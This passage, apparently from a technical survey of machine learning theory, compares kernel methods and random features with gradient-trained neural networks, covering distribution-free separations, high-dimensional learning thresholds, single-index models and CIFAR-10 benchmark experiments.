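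The first step of training shows the connection. Suppose the network's output starts at zero, and let v be the average of y·∇f(x, w₀), which is the direction in which gradient descent first moves the weights. If v is zero, the weights don't move. Otherwise, ⟨v, ∇f(x, w₀)⟩ is a linear function of the tangent features, and its average product with the label is ‖v‖², which is positive. A kernel predictor can therefore do at least slightly better than guessing. It is limited to the initial features, whereas the network can use the first small signal to find better ones.

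### Requiring success on every input distribution

Gradient descent gets a signal about a parity when the input bits are biased, but not when they are uniform. A learner that must succeed on every distribution cannot rely on this bias, and the classes it can learn may be simple enough for fixed features to learn too. Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, posed this as an open problem.

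Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VALG*, formally ask whether a class's dimension complexity is at most a constant times TS whenever SGD, run for T steps on a fully connected ReLU network with S weights, learns every target in the class to within some error ε < 1/4 on every input distribution. Their AI research system settled only restricted cases. In one, the network has one hidden layer and no biases, every target satisfies h(−x) = −h(x), and the error is below 1/(2(n + 1)) for n input coordinates. The bound holds in this case because f(x) − f(−x) is linear when f is the output of such a network, so the n coordinates are the only features needed.

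Feldman and colleagues also asked the question about statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm chooses a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average to within a tolerance τ, without access to individual examples. Gradients averaged over large batches and rounded give similar information, so theorists often use this model as a stand-in for gradient training.

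Patel (September 2026) answered this version in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*. Each input has m³ bits, divided into m blocks of m² bits. A conjunction on a block is a condition on any number of its bits, such as "bit 1 is on and bit 2 is off". Each target has one conjunction per block, and the label is +1 if at least one of them holds.

Razborov and Sherstov proved a theorem in 2010 that implies fixed features do badly on this class. The labels form a matrix with a row for every target and a column for every input. If p features represent every target, their weighted sums give a matrix with the same signs and a rank of at most p. By the theorem, any matrix with these signs has a rank of at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0, so the dimension complexity is also at least 2^(cm).

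The bound also limits kernels with infinitely many features. Suppose K(x, x) is at most 1, and every target is the sign of a function of norm B whose absolute value is at least 1 at every input. A random projection of the features to order B²m³ dimensions then preserves all the signs. The bound applies to the projected features, so B² must be at least of order 2^(cm)/m³.

Like the hardness proof for a single unit, Patel's learner relies on boosting, so it only has to find a predictor slightly better than guessing. If neither label is clearly more common, nearly half of all inputs have the label +1, so one of the m conjunctions must hold on at least 1/(3m) of the inputs. The label is always +1 when that conjunction holds, so the conjunction alone predicts the label with an accuracy of at least 1/2 + 1/(5m).

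Patel uses a 2025 algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren to find a predictor nearly as good as this conjunction. The algorithm works even when no single conjunction fits all the labels. On k bits it takes 2^(k^(1/3)) queries, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so a block of m² bits takes 2^(m^(2/3)). Boosting then brings the error down to 1%. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs 2^100 queries for m = 1,000, compared with 2^1000 fixed features.

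### A network that learns the same class

Patel's algorithm does not train a network. Barzilai notes that the statistical-query model does not always correctly predict what SGD can do. In October 2026 Barzilai proved that gradient training of a ReLU network with one hidden layer also learns Patel's class on every input distribution.

The hidden neurons come in m groups, one for each block. A neuron receives the bits of its own block and, as separate inputs, their negations. Training has two stages:

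1. The algorithm takes a single step on the hidden weights and biases, using a batch of order (m/ε)⁴ examples. It uses only the sign of each derivative, so each weight changes by −1, 0 or +1. While computing the gradient, it adds fresh Gaussian noise to every neuron's bias for every example.
2. It freezes the hidden layer and trains the output weights by SGD on the logistic loss, which is a convex problem.

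The noise makes the first step informative. An example affects a neuron's gradient only if the neuron is on for it, and because of the noise, a few neurons happen to be on for a handful of positive examples and off for the rest of the batch. To see what such a neuron learns, take a block of three bits and the conjunction "bit 1 is on and bit 2 is off", and suppose the neuron is on only for the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1).

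The neuron has six inputs, three for the bits and three for their negations. The sign step adds 1 to the weight of every input that is active in at least one of the two examples. That leaves out "bit 1 is off" and "bit 2 is on", the two ways to violate the conjunction. On a new example, the neuron's weighted sum is lower by 1 for each violation, so the neuron now counts violations. With only the first example, it would also have counted "bit 3 is on" as a violation, although bit 3 is irrelevant to the conjunction.

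The output layer then has to turn these counts into a function that is 1 if there are no violations and close to 0 otherwise. For up to r violations, a polynomial of degree about √r is enough. The small random weights left over from initialisation provide this polynomial, as random features would. Combining counters with different biases cuts off all counts above r.

The choice of r involves a trade-off. A smaller r means a simpler polynomial, but then a neuron may need to pick out as many as 2m²/r examples to count accurately enough, and the chance of this falls exponentially with their number. With r at about m^(4/3), both costs have an exponent of about m^(2/3). The total training cost is at most

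exp(O(m^(2/3)·log²(m/ε))),

where ε is the permitted error rate. Much of this cost is width, because the network must be wide enough to contain the rare neurons that pick out the right examples.

Barzilai restates the gap in terms of a computing budget R. For every large enough R, there is a class that the network learns within the budget but whose dimension complexity is at least R^(c(log R)^(1/3)), for some constant c > 0. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of R, but much more slowly than an exponential in R.

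The gap is also purely asymptotic. If the constants in both exponents were 1 and ε were 0.1, the bound on training computation would fall below 2^m only once m passed about 330 million. The proof's actual constants are much worse, since the exponent of the width contains the cube of a number that is at least 960.

The lower bound covers every feature map, including those designed around the same blocks, so the network's matching architecture does not give it an unfair advantage over fixed features. But the design does weaken the claim that ordinary networks learn this way. The groups of neurons, the negated inputs, the noise on the biases and the single sign step all suit this class, while the question as formally worded is about plain SGD on a fully connected network. Barzilai considers the algorithm natural and the question resolved, but leaves open whether ordinary SGD without added noise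 can achieve a similar separation.

Barzilai also lists Allen-Zhu and Li among the earlier works that assume a specific input distribution, although Allen-Zhu and Li describe their result as distribution-free. Their description is fair, because their guarantee for SGD holds on every distribution. Their proof that kernels fail covers only particular distributions, but one failure is enough to show that kernels do not succeed on all of them.

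The two results differ mainly in what they compare. Allen-Zhu and Li mainly compare errors at a similar number of examples, δ for the network and √δ for a kernel, and the network's error cannot fall below a certain level. Barzilai's result is a superpolynomial gap in dimension, and the network can reach any positive error rate. But Allen-Zhu and Li show that kernels cannot even approximate the target well, while the 2^(cm) bound applies only to features that represent every target exactly.

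### What changes if the features may make mistakes

Karchmer and Malach's main theorem shows that the gap between trained networks and fixed features depends heavily on requiring exact representation. Suppose mini-batch SGD, with gradients rounded to multiples of c, trains a model with p weights for T steps to learn a class of targets on every input distribution. Then, for any probability distribution over the targets, a number of random features polynomial in Tp/c² is enough to approximate most targets on every input distribution.

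The features in the proof are essentially random members of the class. We draw one such function g and one labelled example, then predict with g if it gets the example right and with −g otherwise. On average this is slightly better than guessing, and boosting combines many such predictors into an accurate weighted sum.

The theorem applies only when the gradients are coarse compared with the effect of a single example in the batch. With much finer gradients, SGD can encode individual examples in the weights and simulate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination for parities. The bound on the number of features is also a polynomial of high degree, the 24th power of the statistical-query dimension, which is roughly the largest number of nearly uncorrelated functions in the class.

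Karchmer and Malach also give a class of functions on n bits for which representing every function exactly requires at least 2^(c·n^(1/4)) features, for some constant c > 0. Approximating most targets in the class requires only on the order of 1/ε features, regardless of n.

Their theorem applies to the class that Patel and Barzilai use. Patel's learner implies that the statistical-query dimension of this class is at most 2^(m^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Raising this to the 24th power only multiplies the exponent by a constant, so about that many random features can approximate most of the targets to any fixed accuracy on any input distribution. Only a learner that must represent every target exactly with one set of features needs the full 2^(cm) features.

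## Exact error calculations for high-dimensional inputs

Norm-based guarantees bound the error from above, and most impossibility proofs use a target chosen so that fixed features fail to learn it. A third approach is to calculate how much of a given target a method learns, assuming a simple input distribution and letting the number of examples n grow like a power of the input dimension d. Classical error rates are of little help at this scale because they treat d as fixed and guarantee a small error only when n is exponential in d. The newer calculations suit problems with a hundred or more coordinates and 10⁴ to 10⁸ examples. Unlike the distribution-free separations, they hold only for the assumed input distribution.

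### One polynomial degree at a time

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) study inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere and kernels that depend only on the angle between two inputs in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*. These rotation-invariant kernels include the tangent kernels of fully connected networks of any depth with Gaussian initial weights. Every target function on the sphere is a sum of uncorrelated parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. The degree-ℓ part is the difference between the best polynomial fit of degree at most ℓ and the best fit of degree at most ℓ − 1.

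If the number of training examples n is well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), where d is the input dimension, kernel regression learns the polynomial parts of the target function up to degree ℓ almost perfectly and learns nothing of the higher-degree parts. No other weighted sum of kernels centred at the training inputs does better. With d = 100, learning the linear part takes about 100 examples, the quadratic part 10,000 and the cubic part a million.

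The kernel's eigenvalues explain these thresholds. There are about d^k/k! uncorrelated functions of degree k. For d = 100, there are 100 linear, 5,049 quadratic and 171,600 cubic functions. By symmetry, functions of the same degree have the same eigenvalue. The coefficient aₖ of tᵏ in the kernel's power series is spread over them, so each eigenvalue is about k!·aₖ/d^k.

The counting argument used for parities then gives the lower bound. With 10,000 examples, the predictor can explain on average at most 10,000/171,600, or about 6%, of a cubic part. This holds for every cubic target because the inputs are distributed equally in all directions, whereas for parities it held only for a typical target.

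The parts of the kernel with degree above ℓ act as a built-in penalty. Two random inputs have t of about 1/√d, so high powers of t almost vanish, except between an input and itself, where t = 1. These parts therefore add a nearly constant amount to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, as an explicit penalty would. Ghorbani and colleagues find that this keeps kernel regression close to optimal without an explicit penalty, even though it fits noisy labels exactly. In the same situation, the bound of Arora and colleagues stays at about twice the noise level or more.

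The thresholds are consistent with the earlier guarantee for the cube (w·x)³, whose small norm under the power-series kernel meant that 6,400 examples were enough for an error of 0.1. That calculation used inputs of length 1. In 100 dimensions, w·x is then typically about 0.1 and its cube about 0.004 (root mean square), so predicting zero already achieves an error below 0.1. A cubic part scaled to have variance 1 has a squared norm of about 2.7 million, and the same guarantee needs about 1.1 billion examples.

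A kernel's error depends on the target. For a single rectified linear unit, the parts of degree 0, 1 and 2 make up 97.7% of the mean square, so at d = 100 a kernel learns most of the target from a little over 10,000 examples. The next part, of degree 4, adds only 1.3% and requires on the order of d⁴ examples, or 100 million. The rest, just under 1%, has higher degrees, so no fixed power of d is enough to remove the error completely. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a result that, for suitable activations, gradient descent on a single neuron learns such a target from about d·log d examples. This gap between kernels and gradient descent is much smaller than the one in Yehudai and Shamir's theorem, which needs very long weight vectors, but it applies to every direction w, not only the worst one.

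The number of random features, N, limits the degree of polynomial that can be learned in the same way as the number of training examples, n. With unlimited data and N between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), where d is the input dimension, random features learn the target up to degree ℓ. The proof for kernels is the proof for random features with the training inputs in place of the random weights. A tangent model with N hidden units has Nd features and learns the target up to degree ℓ + 1. In simulations with up to 100 dimensions, random features did no better than a constant prediction on a quadratic target. In 30 and 50 dimensions, the tangent model learned the quadratic target but not a cubic one. Ghorbani and colleagues conjecture that when both n and N are finite, the smaller of the two determines the degree that can be learned.

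### Inputs that vary in the directions that matter

Real inputs are not uniform on a sphere. An image varies mostly in its broad, low-frequency patterns, and its label depends mostly on those patterns too. To model this, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, let the target depend on only d₀ of the d directions, and give the inputs a variance of r² in those directions and 1 in the others. The thresholds keep their form, but an effective dimension replaces d:

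d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

This follows from the eigenvalues. Each relevant direction accounts for a fraction r²/(r²d₀ + d) of the total variance, and a product of k relevant coordinates has an eigenvalue proportional to the kth power of that fraction. The reciprocal of the fraction is d₀ + d/r², which is within a factor of two of d_eff.

With d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, learning a cubic part of the target function takes about 1,024³, or a billion, examples if all directions vary equally. With r² = 8, the effective dimension is 128 and the number falls to about 2 million. With r² = 64, the 16 relevant directions carry half of the total variance and the number is about 4,000. The kernel then does as well as one that uses only the relevant directions.

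Ghorbani and colleagues ran simulations with these dimensions and a target of degree four. The kernel's error followed the effective dimension as predicted. A trained two-layer network had a much smaller error that depended less on r², though it still rose somewhat as r² fell. The theory does not explain this rise, because its result for networks covers only how well they can approximate the target, not the error they reach after training.

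Experiments on images also support the explanation, but only qualitatively, because the structure of real images is more complicated than a few directions with extra variance. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), a two-layer network and the kernels had similar accuracy. Adding high-frequency noise to the training and test images spreads the variance over more directions, and the kernels' accuracy then fell much faster than the network's. The same happened when noise replaced the low-frequency part of the images, which forces a classifier to rely on directions with little variance. Convolutional networks and their tangent kernels showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

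### Predicting a kernel's error on real images

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, turn the same idea into numerical predictions. They measure the variances γ₁, γ₂, … of the inputs along their principal directions and let zᵢ be the coordinate along direction i, scaled to variance 1. They then assume that the kernel's eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials in these coordinates. Hermite polynomials, which begin z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian. The assumed eigenvalue of a product is

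c_k · (the product of the variances of its k factors),

where c_k depends only on the kernel and the typical length of an input. When every variance is 1/d, this gives the eigenvalues on the sphere. When the variances differ, degree alone no longer decides what the kernel learns first. Suppose the first direction has variance 0.1, the hundredth has 0.001, and all the c_k are equal. The square of the first coordinate then has an eigenvalue of 0.01, ten times that of the hundredth coordinate itself, so the kernel learns the square first.

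A formula that several groups had derived earlier converts eigenvalues into errors. For kernel regression with no penalty, find the number κ for which

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n.

The predictor learns a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of the target's coefficient vᵢ on eigenfunction i, so n examples pay for n fully learned functions or a larger number of partly learned ones. The test error is approximately

[Σᵢ (κ/(λᵢ + κ))²·vᵢ² + s²] / [1 − (1/n)·Σᵢ (λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ))²],

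where s² is the variance of the label noise.

For a purely cubic target on the sphere with d = 100 and the power-series kernel, the formula gives an error of about 68% of the target's variance with 100,000 examples and 10% with 550,000. The threshold of a million examples is therefore about right, but at this dimension the error falls gradually rather than abruptly.

For real labels, the coefficients vᵢ have to be estimated from data. Karkada and colleagues evaluate the Hermite polynomials on sample images, remove the correlations that arise because the images are not exactly Gaussian, and measure how strongly each polynomial correlates with the labels. They do this once for each target, typically with 30,000 polynomials and 80,000 images, and reuse the result for every kernel. They never have to compute the eigenvalues of a kernel matrix.

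The tests used CIFAR-5m (millions of synthetic CIFAR-10-style images), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet-32 (small versions of varied photographs). The targets included individual polynomials and real class distinctions, such as vehicles versus animals. The predicted curves closely matched the measured errors. For the polynomial targets, the method also predicted the number of examples needed to reduce the error to 0.5, including the constant factor that threshold theories omit.

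The method needs a kernel that is wide compared with the spread of the data, and inputs that are roughly Gaussian. It did worse on MNIST's handwritten digits and a table of mushroom attributes, whose coordinates are further from Gaussian. The Laplace kernel and the tangent kernel also need variance distributed over enough directions. One measure of this, (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ², is only about 9 for CIFAR-5m, although each image has 3,072 values. Before testing the eigenvalues for these two kernels, Karkada and colleagues therefore partly equalised the variances, which raised the measure to 21 for SVHN and 40 for ImageNet-32. They prove their assumption only for Gaussian inputs, in limits where the kernel is very wide or its coefficients shrink very fast.

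The same eigenvalues are also related to training time in networks that learn features. When Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks on single Hermite polynomials of CIFAR-5m images, the training time was roughly proportional to 1/√λ. So these networks, too, take longer to learn functions of directions in which the inputs vary little.

### Targets that depend on one direction

Kernels and trained networks differ most clearly when the inputs vary equally in all directions but the target depends on only one. In a single-index model, the label is g(z), where z = θ·x, θ is an unknown d-dimensional unit vector and x is a standard Gaussian vector. Any method needs at least on the order of d examples, because θ has d entries. A rotation-invariant kernel needs about d^q examples when g is a polynomial of degree q.

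The difficulty of gradient training depends on the information exponent p, the lowest degree above zero at which g has a Hermite component. The exponent is 3 for z³ − 3z, but 1 for z³, because z³ = (z³ − 3z) + 3z has a degree-1 component. A random weight vector of length 1 starts with an overlap of about 1/√d with θ. The part of the average gradient that points towards θ is proportional to the overlap raised to the power p − 1, so it is about d^(−(p−1)/2). Detecting a signal that small among noisy gradients takes about d^(p−1) examples.

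*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) shows that using each batch twice almost removes this cost. The table compares the approaches, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Method | Examples needed | For z³ − 3z with d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernel | d^q | 1,000,000 |
| SGD that uses each example once (p at least 2) | d^(p−1) | 10,000 |
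| Lower limit for correlational queries | d^(p/2) | 1,000 |
| SGD that uses each batch twice | d | 100 |

A correlational query is limited to the average of the label times some function of the input. On fresh data, the squared-loss gradient also depends on the label only through such averages. A second gradient step on the same example provides more information about the label. If a neuron σ(w·x) starts at w = 0, the first step moves w to a multiple of y·x. In the second step, the slope σ′(w·x) therefore depends on y, and the update contains powers of the label such as y²x and y³x.

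These powers can be used to find θ even when the label itself cannot. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y·z is zero, but the average of y³·z is 324, so the average of y³x is 324·θ, a multiple of the unknown direction. Lee and colleagues prove that for every polynomial g, some power of the label has an information exponent of 1, or of 2 if g is even, meaning that x and −x always have the same label. The generative exponent, p*, is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. When p* is above 2, which happens only for functions that are not polynomials, their method needs about d^(p*−1) examples.

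The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the degree of g. The algorithm also differs from ordinary training. It trains the first layer before the second, removes the part of each gradient that would change the length of the weight vector, averages new weights with old ones, and gives every neuron its own random polynomial activation. In an experiment with z³ − 3z (up to scale), however, an ordinary rectified linear network with 1,024 neurons behaved the same way. Repeated steps on one batch reached a low test error with n roughly proportional to d, while SGD on fresh data had not found the direction after far more examples.

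In 2026 several results narrowed down what gradient training can do here:

- Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, reduce the number of examples to the larger of d and d^(p*/2), up to logarithms. This matches the lower bound for statistical-query algorithms, but their training procedure also perturbs the weights.
- *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) finds a smaller gap for quadratic targets, where SGD on fresh examples needs about d·log d of them and gradient descent on the full dataset needs fewer.
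- Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, prove that unmodified SGD on fresh examples needs about d^(p−1) of them for bounded targets with p of at least 2. Earlier proofs covered only idealised versions of SGD.

The last result limits how much plain SGD can gain over a kernel. The function z²·exp(−z²) has an information exponent of 4, so a kernel needs about d⁴ examples to learn anything beyond the function's average, while plain SGD needs about d³ to find the first signal, a single factor of d fewer. SGD's advantage is much larger for a target such as z + (z⁵ − 10z³ + 15z), because SGD can find the direction early from the linear term, while a kernel still needs d⁵ examples to learn the rest.

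Barzilai and Shamir also show that SGD on a two-layer network makes almost no progress for exp(d^(1/3)) steps when the target is the single-index function sin(u·x), with u of length √d. This result is asymptotic, and at d = 1,000 the bound is only about 22,000 steps. Their applications use Gaussian inputs and the correlation loss, which falls as the product of the prediction and the label grows, and do not cover repeated passes over the data.

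### Targets that depend on several directions

In a multi-index model the target depends on a few directions, and SGD may find them one after another. Consider z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, where each zᵢ is the coordinate along a different unknown direction. SGD can find the first direction from the term z₁. The second term is then linear in z₂, and once the second direction is found, the third term is linear in z₃. The number of examples SGD needs depends on the largest jump in degree, called the leap, which is 1 for this target. The product z₁z₂z₃ alone has a leap of 3, because it has no lower-degree terms from which SGD could find the directions. A rotation-invariant kernel needs about d³ examples for either target. According to *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026), rigorous results for general multi-index models are still scarce.

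Other calculations describe networks after training rather than during it. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) studies networks trained on parities of a few bits by gradient descent with weight decay and added Gaussian noise. In their theory, an infinitely wide network with the usual scaling is a kernel method and improves smoothly with more data, whereas a finite one abruptly aligns with the relevant bits once it has enough examples. The basic theory predicted roughly when this happens but greatly underestimated how much the error then fell. Allowing the typical size of the weights to differ between input coordinates made the predictions match the measured curves.

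*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) considers targets that depend on many directions at once. A teacher network with random weights produces the labels. Its width is proportional to the input dimension d, and the number of examples is proportional to d². The paper calculates the lowest error any method could achieve. With enough data, the best predictor recovers the weights of the teacher's individual neurons, and its error falls below that of the best kernel. In an example with 150-dimensional inputs and 75 hidden neurons, this predictor also beat a random-feature model with about three times as many features as the network has weights.

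However, Barbier and colleagues reached this optimum in simulations by starting their sampling algorithm close to the teacher's weights. Practical algorithms that start elsewhere can get stuck at worse solutions, depending on the target. The theory does not describe how training proceeds.

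## Experiments that compare kernels with trained networks

Real data rarely meet the assumptions behind exact error calculations, and norm-based bounds are usually too loose to predict accuracy, so researchers have also run kernels and trained networks on the same datasets. Most of these comparisons date from 2016 to 2023, and their scores are outdated because later methods reached much higher accuracies. They still help to explain which properties of a kernel or a network matter on real data.

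### The two designed kernels in 2016

Heinemann and colleagues first tested their averaged-network kernel on data that suit it. They labelled points in a square using a random threshold network with two inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 20 units, then created a margin by removing training points near the boundary between the labels. Averaged over 700 repetitions, their kernel beat the Gaussian kernel and two of Cho and Saul's arc-cosine kernels at every margin, though its advantage over the Gaussian kernel was at most about 3.5 percentage points. The labelling network has 900 weights, so with L = 2 the stable-ball guarantee would require more than 10²⁷⁰ examples, evidently far more than the kernel needed.

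Heinemann and colleagues used the same data to compare the exact kernel with sampling. They drew random networks with the correct layer sizes, used their outputs as features and fitted a linear classifier. The classifier's error fell as the number of networks rose from about 100 to 10,000, but stayed above the exact kernel's error.

On real photographs, the exact averaged-network kernel had almost no advantage over a Gaussian kernel. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, both classified 81.8% of the test images correctly, while the arc-cosine kernel for rectified linear units reached 82.5%. On STL-10, a similar task with fewer labelled images, the averaged-network kernel reached 62.6% and the Gaussian kernel 61.7%.

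These scores are due in large part to preprocessing that Heinemann and colleagues took from an earlier study. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* that a Gaussian kernel reaches only about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 2016 experiments also did not include a trained threshold network, so they did not test whether the kernel predictor does as well as the network it is meant to match.

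Zhang and colleagues compared their power-series kernel with a trained fully connected network, which had one hidden layer of 500 units, and with LeNet5, a classic convolutional network that applies the same small filters at every position in an image. They used handwritten digits from MNIST and three harder versions of it, with 10,000 images for training, 2,000 for choosing settings and 50,000 for testing. The table gives the error rates.

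| Task | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | LeNet5 | Kernel for one hidden layer | Kernel for four hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 9.53% | 4.98% | 2.08% | 3.31% | 3.08% |
| Rotated digits | 46.01% | 14.72% | 9.27% | 9.71% | 8.78% |
| Image background | 28.05% | 28.68% | 9.35% | 22.39% | 22.13% |
| Rotated, with image background | 66.93% | 63.91% | 32.36% | 53.72% | 52.94% |

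The kernel outperformed the fully connected network on all four tasks, but did much worse than LeNet5 when the digits had photographs behind them. The power-series kernel depends only on the inner product of two images. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves every inner product, and therefore every prediction, unchanged, so the kernel cannot use information about which pixels are neighbours. A background also adds to the inner product at hundreds of pixels unrelated to the digit. LeNet5's filters respond to local strokes wherever they occur, so a background affects them less.

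Adding layers hardly helped the kernel, because the deeper version is still a function of the same inner product. The kernel narrowly beat LeNet5 on rotated digits, but Zhang and colleagues straightened slanted digits before applying it, which may have undone part of the rotation. They do not make clear whether the networks also received the straightened images.

### Convolutional kernels

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave an efficient way to compute the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. The method uses a recursion like the one for fully connected networks, except that each layer compares positions in the two input images and sums the results over neighbouring positions.

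The network's last step determines which positions the kernel compares. If the output layer has a separate weight for every position, the kernel compares each patch of one image only with the patch in the same place in the other. With global average pooling, the network first averages each filter's response over the whole image. The kernel then compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other, so it can match an object that appears in different places. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the kernel must compare about a million pairs of positions at every layer, for every pair of images.

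Arora and colleagues compared kernels with trained networks on CIFAR-10, using the squared loss and no data augmentation (extra training images made by flipping or cropping the originals). With 11 layers and pooling, the kernel reached 77.4% accuracy, about ten points above the best earlier result for a fixed Gaussian-process kernel. A finite network with the same design reached 82.9%. Without pooling, the kernel was more accurate than the network with up to six layers. The kernel's accuracy stayed between 64% and 66% at every depth, while the network's rose from 60% with three layers to 76% with 21.

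Another comparison of exact and sampled kernels used the easier task of telling aeroplanes from cars. For the 11-layer design with pooling, the exact kernel reached 95.4% accuracy. A kernel made from the gradients of a random finite network with 128 channels reached 56.6%, barely better than guessing.

One likely reason is the wide spread of the pooled kernel's eigenvalues. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) trained the linear approximation of a pooled network for more than ten million steps, but its training accuracy never exceeded 90%. They attribute this to the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalues, which pooling increases by a factor of about 1,024, the number of pixels. Gradient descent fits directions with small eigenvalues slowly, and rounding errors can be larger than those eigenvalues. In single-precision arithmetic, pooled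 kernels ran into numerical problems at about 10,000 examples.

### Which networks beat their kernels

Lee and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of this period, training on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They began with plain networks, trained with a small learning rate and no regularisation, and then added common training techniques one at a time. The ranges in the table cover two ways of scaling the weights. The conjugate kernel corresponds to training only the last layer.

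| Architecture | Plain network | Tangent kernel | Conjugate kernel | Best kernel with augmentation | Best network with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46–48% | 58% | 59% | 62% | 69% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 57–61% | 67% | 67% | 73% | 86% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80–81% | 77% | 78% | 85% | 87% |

The kernels were more accurate than plain networks in two of the three designs. For fully connected networks, this was mainly because a finite network's predictions depend on its random initial weights, while an infinitely wide network's do not. Averaging the predictions of 64 networks with different initial weights removed most of this randomness and raised accuracy to 58%, level with the kernels.

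When the networks and kernels both used augmentation and their best settings, the networks were more accurate in every design. The gap was largest for convolutional networks without pooling, which is consistent with their kernel never comparing different positions. An infinitely wide network of this kind therefore gains nothing from using the same filter everywhere. A finite network can gain from it, but only when training takes it far from the kernel regime. With one of the weight scalings, weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) and early stopping together raised the network's accuracy from 61% to 76%, while the corresponding kernels stayed at 67%.

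On these images, the conjugate kernel usually predicted at least as well as the tangent kernel, even though the tangent kernel describes training more completely. The conjugate kernel also needed about half the memory and computation.

Preprocessing again had a large effect. Whitening rescales the inputs so that their directions have more equal variances. Partial whitening raised the pooled tangent kernel's accuracy from 77% to 83%. The networks gained less, so the gap shrank to one to two percentage points. This agrees with the high-dimensional calculations, in which a kernel needs many more examples to learn from directions with little variance. Full whitening made both kernels and networks worse, presumably because it amplifies noise as much as detail.

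### Millions of examples

Kernel methods had rarely been used on more than about 50,000 images because of the size of the kernel matrix. Adlam and colleagues spread the computation over many machines and reached five million images. At that size the matrix takes up about 100 terabytes, even though only half of it has to be stored because it is symmetric. They solved the regression problem by conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only products of the matrix with vectors.

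Their best kernel comes from a ten-layer convolutional architecture called Myrtle. Computing its matrix for the unaugmented CIFAR-10 training set takes about 300 hours on a GPU, compared with less than a minute for a Gaussian kernel. With augmentation that made the training set 20 times larger, and the kernel matrix about 400 times larger, it classified 91.2% of the test images correctly, which was a record for a pure kernel method. Trained networks were already well ahead, and by 2021 networks pretrained on larger image collections had passed 99%.

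On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes and larger images, the kernel reached 44.7%. It did relatively better at predicting properties of proteins and small molecules, where Adlam and colleagues obtained results competitive with the best methods of the time.

With 1.6 million training images, the team tried four methods that reduce computation by replacing the full kernel matrix with smaller pieces or with a matrix of limited rank. All four became more accurate as the pieces or the rank grew, but none matched the full solution, even at a size of 50,000. The theory of random features guarantees the full kernel's rate with far fewer features only when the target is smooth enough relative to the kernel, and real labels may not satisfy that condition.

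### How fast the error falls

The ranking of two methods can change as the training set grows, so *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) compares how quickly test error falls as training examples are added. In many experiments the error falls roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of examples, and a larger β means that the error falls faster as n grows.

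Vyas and colleagues trained three models to distinguish dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a collection of synthetic images: a Myrtle network with 64 channels in its first layer, that network's tangent kernel at its random initial weights, and the tangent kernel of the infinitely wide version of the network. All three used the same loss, optimiser and settings.

| Method | β | Data needed to halve the error |
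|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width tangent kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Finite-width tangent kernel at the start | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

If these rates continue, the kernels will fall further behind as the amount of data grows. The network still outperformed the kernels when the researchers changed the learning rate by moderate factors, used full-batch gradient descent, removed momentum or trained to convergence. It also outperformed them at widths of 16 and 1,024, where β was about 0.28.

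In theory, a wide enough network must behave like its infinite-width kernel, so its advantage over the kernel must eventually disappear as it widens. When Vyas and colleagues widened a network trained on 4,000 examples, its error first fell and then rose towards the kernel's. The effect was stronger on photographs of house numbers, with 1,000 examples and widths up to 4,096. The equivalence theorems require a width much larger than the number of examples, whereas practical networks are usually trained on far more examples than they have units per layer.

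*Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) had already suggested an explanation. The kernel of an infinitely wide Bayesian network depends only on settings chosen in advance, so the network cannot learn a representation from its data. A finite network can learn one, and this flexibility helps when the assumptions built into the kernel are wrong.

The result compares a network with its own tangent kernel, so it does not rule out another fixed kernel that improves as quickly. Adlam and colleagues found that β depends strongly on the kernel's design. β was smallest for a fully connected kernel, larger for a convolutional one and largest for the Myrtle kernel, and performance improved fairly steadily over four to five orders of magnitude in dataset size.

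### Kernels taken from trained networks

One can compute the tangent kernel at any point in training from the gradients at the current weights. If training has improved the network's features, the later kernel should predict better than the initial one.

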